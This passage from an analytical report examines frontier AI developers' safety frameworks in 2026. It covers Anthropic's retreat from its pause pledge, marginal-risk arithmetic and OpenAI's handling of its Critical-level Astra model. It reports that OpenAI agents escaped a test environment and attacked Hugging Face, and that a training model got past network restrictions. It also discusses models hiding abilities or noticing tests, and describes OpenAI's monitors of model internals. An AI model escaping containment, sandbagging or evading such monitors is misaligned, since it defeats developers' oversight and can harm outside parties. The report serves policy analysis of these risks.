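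| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both assessments, but Google DeepMind ranks above Meta here and just below it in the framework study. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because other ratings count published research and reports on individual models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, still had not published a framework two years after promising one at the Seoul summit.

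The Index can also be used to test best practice in the way the peer ceiling does. Anthropic had the best letter grade, alone or jointly, in all six areas, so a company that combined the best grades would get Anthropic's results, including a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. Combining the best results on each of the 37 indicators might produce higher grades, but the institute does not publish grades at that level in its summary. Several of the experts have long warned about catastrophic risk, and a panel with other views might have graded more generously.

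The Index's most important finding for the Seoul commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach dangerous thresholds, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The published findings support only the milder claim that companies have given up or loosened their unconditional promises.

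### Whether known methods could be enough

Better documents would not help much if no known method can make a very capable model safe. A safety case is the most direct test of this, because it has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the approach spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A developer cannot make a safety case just by listing the best practices it followed or showing that it obeyed its framework. It must also explain why obeying the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

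In an example for a chatbot, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This illustrative limit is 2,000 times stricter than the British limit for an accident that kills 50. The developer then uses tests of the model's abilities to argue that it is not capable enough to cause such an event.

This argument stops working once a model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI accepted in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached this point in hacking. The developer must then show either that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues, who support safety cases, wrote in October 2024 that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure" the safety of such systems. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still doubted that safety cases suited AI.

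Safety engineers disagree with some of this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that established methods could transfer to AI but that AI researchers have not adopted them properly. Aerospace engineers call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a clean test flight is only part of the evidence. Most safety cases proposed for AI begin when the model is finished and argue that testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to start before training, with choices such as what data to leave out, and to continue until the developer retires the model. This would improve safety cases, but it would not supply a missing safeguard. Their criticism also suggests that developers now relying on safety cases use the name of a proven method but not much of its content.

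Collman, Rogero and Brewer attack the frameworks more fundamentally. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, review five frameworks from between 2023 and early 2025. They write for themselves and not for the whole institute. Their main points are:

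- A framework should estimate the total risk to society and stop work if that exceeds the expected benefits. The companies list particular dangers instead, and so in effect assume that the dangers missing from the list are small.
- No framework states what residual risk is acceptable or sets out a way to estimate probabilities, although agencies such as NASA publish both the estimated chance of disaster and the level at which they would stop.
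- Tests show the least that a model can do, not the most. Later users may get more out of it, and a capable model might hide its abilities, but companies treat a model that tests below a threshold as being below it.

Extending the invented example shows why the last point matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. With the ability, the model would create a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000; without it, the model is harmless. The developer's tests detect the ability 70% of the time when it is present. If the tests don't detect it, the chance that the model has it anyway is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80), or about 7%. The yearly risk is then about 7 in 100,000, seven times the example's ceiling, yet a framework based on thresholds would require no extra safeguards because the model passed the tests.

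Collman and colleagues also think that building superintelligence with current understanding would most likely end in disaster. Many developers would reject that premise, but the three criticisms do not depend on it, and Stelling and colleagues confirmed the lack of probabilities in a larger set of frameworks. A developer could object that any figure it published would be a guess. The essay's answer is that others can correct a published guess, while a decision to proceed relies on the same guess but leaves it unstated. That is persuasive if the figure comes with a wide range, but a single precise number could mislead people more than admitting ignorance would.

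### The developers' reply

Developers have defended flexible frameworks partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest American developers. The Forum says the particular difficulty with frameworks is that they must prepare for capabilities and risks that do not exist yet. It also warns, in a 2025 report that Stelling and colleagues cite, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

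Uncertainty is a fair reason to keep mitigations flexible. A company that fixed them years ahead might have to choose between breaking its word and using an outdated method, and Stelling and colleagues accept that vague frameworks may suit a company that is still learning how to manage risk. But uncertainty is not a reason for a vague promise to stop, because a company that promises not to release a model until it can show that the risk is below a stated level is still free to use any method.

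The point about competition is true, but it does not affect whether a model is safe. If two developers each relax their safeguards because the other has done so, both can claim they added little risk even as the total rises. The Forum's argument better supports having a government or an agreement set one ceiling for everyone, which would remove the disadvantage. Without a common ceiling, a company that keeps to its threshold may lose business to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer.

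Some evidence suggests that protections are improving. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to outside audits, OpenAI with broad external testing, and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Meta now pays researchers who report flaws linked to catastrophic risks. The experts also consider Anthropic's classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous exchanges, a constructive attempt, but they judge the industry's overall efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate".

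Most of these are improvements in testing and oversight, and none measures how much risk the mitigations remove. To measure even part of that, companies would have to report, for example, how often equally skilled attackers defeat the safeguards on each successive model. These figures would have to be read alongside the model's abilities. If a new filter halved the number of successful attacks on a model that could do ten times as much damage as its predecessor, the residual risk would still be five times higher.

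## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from an absolute safety level to a comparison with competitors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework for frontier AI, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The policy began as an adequacy benchmark with a stop rule, but in February 2026 Anthropic removed that rule and made its most demanding safeguards depend on what its competitors do.

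### The pledge to stop, 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 defined levels of model capability, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the mitigations that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Like the other developers that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic gave no figure for an acceptable level.

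The pledge always had an exception. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Version 2.0 widened the exception. If a competitor passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent mitigations, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own mitigations and would press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, although many readers thought the pledge was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

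In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous exchanges about chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers were part of the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, which mainly address attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise. Anthropic had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models became that capable.

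Anthropic also judged its own compliance. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports small lapses in the first year, such as a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published version 3.0 two weeks later.

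### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the structure and reasoning of version 3.0. Anthropic's main reason for moving to a comparison with competitors is a collective-action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others went ahead, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

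The policy therefore has two lists of mitigations, one of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and one of recommendations that would keep catastrophic risk low if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic uses the recommendations as a guide but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strong mitigations and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and commits to stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because that uncertainty is now a reason not to require strong safeguards, whereas before it was a reason to keep them.

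| Version | In force from | Change that affects the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if the next level's mitigations are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for competitors with weaker mitigations |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause pledge removed; company plans separated from industry recommendations |
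| 3.1 | April 2026 | Explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold not met if overall progress is steady or slowing |

### One row of the threshold table

The policy's table has four capability thresholds. The one for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how much the two lists can differ.

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A well-resourced team could use the model to develop and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
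| Anthropic's own plan | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses; identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them |
| Recommendation for the industry | Make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its parameters |

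Anthropic's threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic expects the recommendation to require security at roughly RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Its own plan guarantees only ASL-3, which it designed mainly to stop weaker attackers. Anthropic may do more, but the policy would not require it to if its models crossed the threshold tomorrow.

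Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its recommendations for the industry in two of the table's rows, which cover known chemical and biological weapons and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot "make guarantees about the safety level". Its plans therefore fall furthest short of its recommendations in two of the most dangerous cases, where nobody may have a good enough method. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that if the recommendations are what it takes to keep people safe, anything less is insufficient by definition.

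The "strong argument" replaces the detailed lists of controls in earlier versions, which Anthropic came to see as too rigid for future models. A strong argument is much like a safety case. The developer chooses its methods and has to show that they work, so it can adopt a new safeguard without a new rule. But Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about its own models.

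### Three scenarios for a delay

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors. Two of the three apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. If computing power and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. Under version 3.4, AI tools that only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down do not count.

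| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it commits to | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
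| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better mitigation, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it | Not necessarily |

When Anthropic has a clear lead, it must meet an adequacy benchmark or stop, but this rule lapses when a rival catches up. If its competitors are all safe, Anthropic has to match them. The upleveling commitment is ordinary best practice with an allowance for cost, and it resembles Learned Hand's reasoning about the tugs. The commitment is weaker in one respect, because it requires only an effort, whereas the tug owner was liable for failing to carry a good radio and an honest effort to get one would not obviously have excused him.

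None of the scenarios requires a delay in a close race where even one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to handle. The first two also require clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing in private, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Marginal risk among five developers

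Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its own systems pose relatively low risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A hypothetical example shows when such an argument justifies continuing.

Suppose five developers have similar models and equal numbers of users, and risk is proportional to use. One developer uses the best known measures, and its model creates a risk of catastrophe of 10 in 100,000 a year, the same as the capable model in the earlier example. The other four are less careful, and each of their models creates a risk of 20 in 100,000 a year. Risks this small can be added, so the total is 90 in 100,000 a year.

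The careful developer's absolute risk is ten times the ceiling of 1 in 100,000, so an adequacy benchmark would require it to stop. Its marginal risk is the total risk if it continues minus the total risk if it stops, which depends on how everyone else reacts.

| What the careful developer does, and what follows | Total yearly risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| It continues | 90 |
| It pauses, and its users do without | 80 |
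| It pauses, and half its users move to the other four | 90 |
| It pauses, and all its users move to the other four | 100 |
| It pauses, all its users move, and the others feel less pressure and cut their risk per user by 15% | 85 |
| It pauses, no users move, and the others lose the benefit of its safety research, so their risk per user rises by 25% | 100 |

Let a be the careful developer's risk, b the risk that its rivals would create with the same number of users, and s the share of its users who would switch to those rivals if it paused. A pause changes the total risk by sb − a, so it raises the total only if s is greater than a/b, which here means more than half of the users. If the developer is no safer than its rivals, a/b is at least 1 and a pause cannot raise the risk through switching. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its being substantially safer than the companies that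 would take its place, or on its safety research helping them. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades, which gave Anthropic a C+, support the claim that it is more careful than most, but they do not estimate risk.

The example also assumes that the danger comes from users. A misaligned model might do its damage inside the company that trains it, and a pause would remove that risk without sending users to competitors. The pause could still raise total risk if rivals sped up, but the collective-action argument is weaker here than it is for misuse.

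If users always switch to another developer, the careful developer's marginal risk is minus 10. Each of the others has a marginal risk of 2.5, because without it, its users would spread evenly over the remaining four and the total would fall from 90 to 87.5. The five marginal risks add up to zero, even though the public faces a total risk of 90. Each developer's calculation is correct, but none accounts for the total. The word "unavoidably" is the problem, because a single company cannot avoid its rivals' risk but five companies acting together, or a government, can.

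If all five adopted the careful developer's measures, the total would fall to 50, which is ten times what it would be if each stayed under the ceiling. Industry-wide best practice would therefore be an improvement but would still fail the adequacy test.

### When the baseline moves

A comparison with competitors also becomes less demanding as the competitors become more dangerous. Suppose the five developers release new models in turn, and each accepts a model 20% riskier than the most dangerous one already on the market. After five releases, the riskiest model is about two and a half times as dangerous as at the start (1.2^5), although each developer added only 20%. The same compounding can happen under the EU Code's safe-reference rule, but there a provider compares its new model with one it knows well instead of depending on a rival's decision.

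European railway engineers use a principle that prevents this, known in French as *globalement au moins aussi bon*. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. The first of the riskier models would fail this test. The principle suits railways because an existing line has an accident record, passengers already accept its risk, and the new system often replaces the old one. AI models lack such a record, and a new model usually adds to those already available. Applied to the five developers, the principle would stop the risk per model from growing, but it would not reduce the existing risk of 90 in 100,000.

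Another solution is to fix the date of the comparison, so that a rival's recent release does not make a new model look harmless. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a team would have needed a leading specialist with only the best AI models of 2023 available. OpenAI uses 2021 for its biological tier. But these dates apply only to deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic can still take its rivals' current models into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

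Stelling and colleagues found that Meta and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind's framework provides for comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models, while Meta's promise to stop covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Meta's condition therefore depends on what rival models can do, however good their safeguards are. If all of Anthropic's rivals can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic has to match them, but Meta's wording does not address this case. Anthropic's commitments are also clearer about when a delay must start and end, though they may seldom apply.

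### Whether Anthropic should have kept the pledge

Anthropic's case for the change rests on uncertain evidence about risk as well as on competition. In its announcement, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic could respond cautiously inside the company, but it had little evidence to persuade governments or rivals to act.

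Anthropic also concluded that some safeguards were beyond any single company. RAND calls its fifth security level, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. The old policy required Anthropic to stop when the best known measures were not good enough, and Anthropic decided it did not want stopping to be its only option.

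Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, has defended the change at length. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Williams and Freund report a related argument, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly mitigations or a pause. This is probably the best argument for the change. A company that both measures the danger and faces the consequences of finding it will be tempted to find less, and negligence law can similarly discourage companies from investigating risks. However, the argument also supports keeping the stop rule and having someone outside the company measure the danger.

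Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later came to view it more favourably. They see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and honoured it, which in its view would have meant losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and explained why, which they prefer. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

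Critics worry that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that disclosing such risks in a report would not cause the public reaction that a pause would. They also worry that other companies may copy the retreat without the added transparency. They object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they argue that if only regulation can solve the collective-action problem, the company should be campaigning harder for it.

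The concern about understating risk remains. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing and a record of its advocacy if it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic can avoid these requirements by concluding that the absolute risk is low, so it still has an incentive to understate risk, though a much weaker one than when the alternative was a pause.

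Critics object mostly to the broken promise. thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but argues that people had relied on its commitments, and that breaking them makes later trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, compares the policy's history with the company's valuation, which was about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, without claiming that one caused the other. The author accepts the logic of the collective-action argument and finds it more worrying that the industry's most safety-focused company dropped its pledge for sound reasons.

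The documents partly support the charge that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when the pledge began to constrain it. Anthropic had not yet been forced to pause, and it wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". But it acted because it expected those levels to constrain it, two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds. A pledge to stop has little value if the company withdraws it when stopping becomes likely. Giving notice is still better than breaking the pledge in secret, and it lets governments plan on the assumption that companies will not stop by themselves.

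In the autumn, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the abandoned commitments in a list of ways he thought Anthropic had failed to live up to its stated concerns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filtering of biological content, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's SB 53. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these were substantial sacrifices. They are evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but the old pledge was supposed to make those intentions less important.

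Calvin also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet its legal obligations. He says it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. California's attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its SB 53 framework, but probably not for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy alone. Anthropic is still a signatory of the EU Code, which allows it to proceed only if it judges a model's systemic risks acceptable and makes no general exception for cases where competitors are careless.

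### What Anthropic reports about absolute risk

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after mitigations for each type of threat and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

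In August 2026 Anthropic judged the risk to be low. In the section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, it argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that its defences are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Anthropic also says it could be wrong, because models may be better at hiding their abilities or noticing tests than it believes, and dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow.

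Verbal claims like these are compatible with a wide range of risk. Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, and that the claims are independent steps that must all fail within a year for a catastrophe to happen. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 8 in 10,000, which is 80 times the example's ceiling. These figures are invented, and smaller ones would fit the words equally well. Without an agreed ceiling, readers cannot tell whether "low" means acceptable.

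METR, an outside reviewer, reached a similar conclusion with better access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. The review is stronger evidence than a company's assessment of itself, although it covered only one section of the report and Anthropic could redact non-public information from it.

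In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that it might soon meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the card, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company expects its research to go.

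The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives, since Anthropic announced that it had crossed its most serious line once doing so no longer meant a pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used the version 3.0 threshold to define the higher of its two AI research levels. Under version 2.2, the same finding would probably have required safeguards beyond ASL-3, or a pause unless Anthropic invoked the exception. Version 3.4 instead calls for security research projects, close monitoring of the company's own AI development, and Risk Reports with external review. Only two of the competitor scenarios can force a delay, and neither clearly applies with several rivals close behind.

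### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

Amodei proposed a collective remedy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, which urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The news agency ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported his three steps as outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment.

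In the five-developer example, if the careful developer pauses alone, total risk rises when more than half its users move to rivals. If it persuades three others to pause too, the remaining developer's risk is 20 plus the risk from serving the users it gains from the other four. The total exceeds 90 only if more than 87.5% of the four's users move to it. An agreement can therefore reduce risk without including every developer, but it must include any that could replace the rest. Amodei is particularly concerned about authoritarian states, which he says must not build AI first.

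On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei announced that initial training of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, or later if safety work fell behind. He called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors.

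None of the scenarios in Appendix A clearly required the delay, so removing the pledge did not mean that Anthropic would never slow down alone. The delay also weakens the claim that a careful company cannot afford to wait, at least for a few weeks. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is poor evidence about the cost of a long pause. Amodei still describes stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and says the company would stop if it came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely.

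In the same essay he called for rules "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the promise in the first two versions of Anthropic's policy, except that the law would impose it on every developer. He also wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests, so that testing is not left only to the companies that a bad result would hurt. A legislature that adopted the proposal would still have to decide how much safety a given capability requires, which Anthropic's old policy specified in detail only up to ASL-3.

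## OpenAI's Astra model at the Critical threshold

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop before ever having to act on it. OpenAI kept a similar rule in its safety framework, and in the summer of 2026 one of its models reached the level where the rule applied. On 1 September OpenAI declared that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest risk level in the framework, and two days later it began to release the model. No developer had previously placed a model at the top level of its own framework.

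### The halt rule

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

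- It can find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

For a High model, OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it promises to have them during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Under the framework, OpenAI will also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

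OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify a safeguards standard for the Critical level. An appendix lists possible safeguards and ways of testing them, but only for the High level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

The halt therefore ends when OpenAI writes a standard, and OpenAI decides what goes into it. Under the German Atomic Energy Act, a public authority decided which precautions were necessary, and the applicant had to wait if nobody could build them.

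"Sufficiently minimize" is adequacy language, because a developer cannot satisfy it just by doing its best. To apply this standard, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, chooses safeguards against each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what result counts as a pass. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then considers whether it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, given the model's abilities, the evidence for the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create.

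OpenAI claimed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version set stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, judged the new version clearly better than the old one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

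The framework also uses marginal risk, though more cautiously than Anthropic's current policy. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
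- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is weak by itself, since a developer can easily do better than a rival that has almost no safeguards. The first provides most of the protection, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it meets that condition. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. However, the advisory group considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to publicly acknowledge a change does not apply to that step.

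### From the first warning to the release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra and pauses work on the model that falls short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
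| 3 September | It begins the release |
| 20 September | A model in training gets past network restrictions, and OpenAI halts training and testing of its strongest models |
| 28 September | It publishes guidelines on safety cases for training; the press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 November | It proposes common capability thresholds for the industry |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached the conclusion it announced on 7 August only the night before. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and had informed the White House.

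The August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development in response to safety concerns.

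OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

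Some Astra training and testing continued throughout August under the stricter controls, so OpenAI never completely halted the model's development. This probably did not break the framework, because the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not formally declare that Astra had reached it until 1 September, when it also announced that the safeguards were ready.

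By the same reasoning, however, a developer that delays the formal finding until its safeguards are ready will never have to halt under the rule. OpenAI does not seem to have exploited this, since it announced its suspicion within a day and slowed down more than three weeks before it was sure. But a less careful company with the same rule could have kept working without telling anyone.

### When OpenAI wrote the Critical standard

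OpenAI published at least an outline of its requirements for development on 18 August, when it described the new controls on its training systems. It restarted the largest training run ten days later.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, OpenAI set out two requirements for releasing a model with Astra's hacking ability. Its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using the model to attack well-protected systems, and they must be able to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

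OpenAI may have settled these requirements internally some weeks earlier, but outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met an independent standard or OpenAI wrote the standard around the safeguards it had. The order matters because a company that already knows how much risk remains can choose a standard that allows it. Neither requirement gives a number, so readers cannot tell how robust or rapid the safeguards had to be.

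OpenAI also released Astra under the April 2025 framework, although it had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in progress, but OpenAI had apparently not published it by early December. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October, but that document describes how models should behave, not when the company may build or release them.

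### What the tests compared

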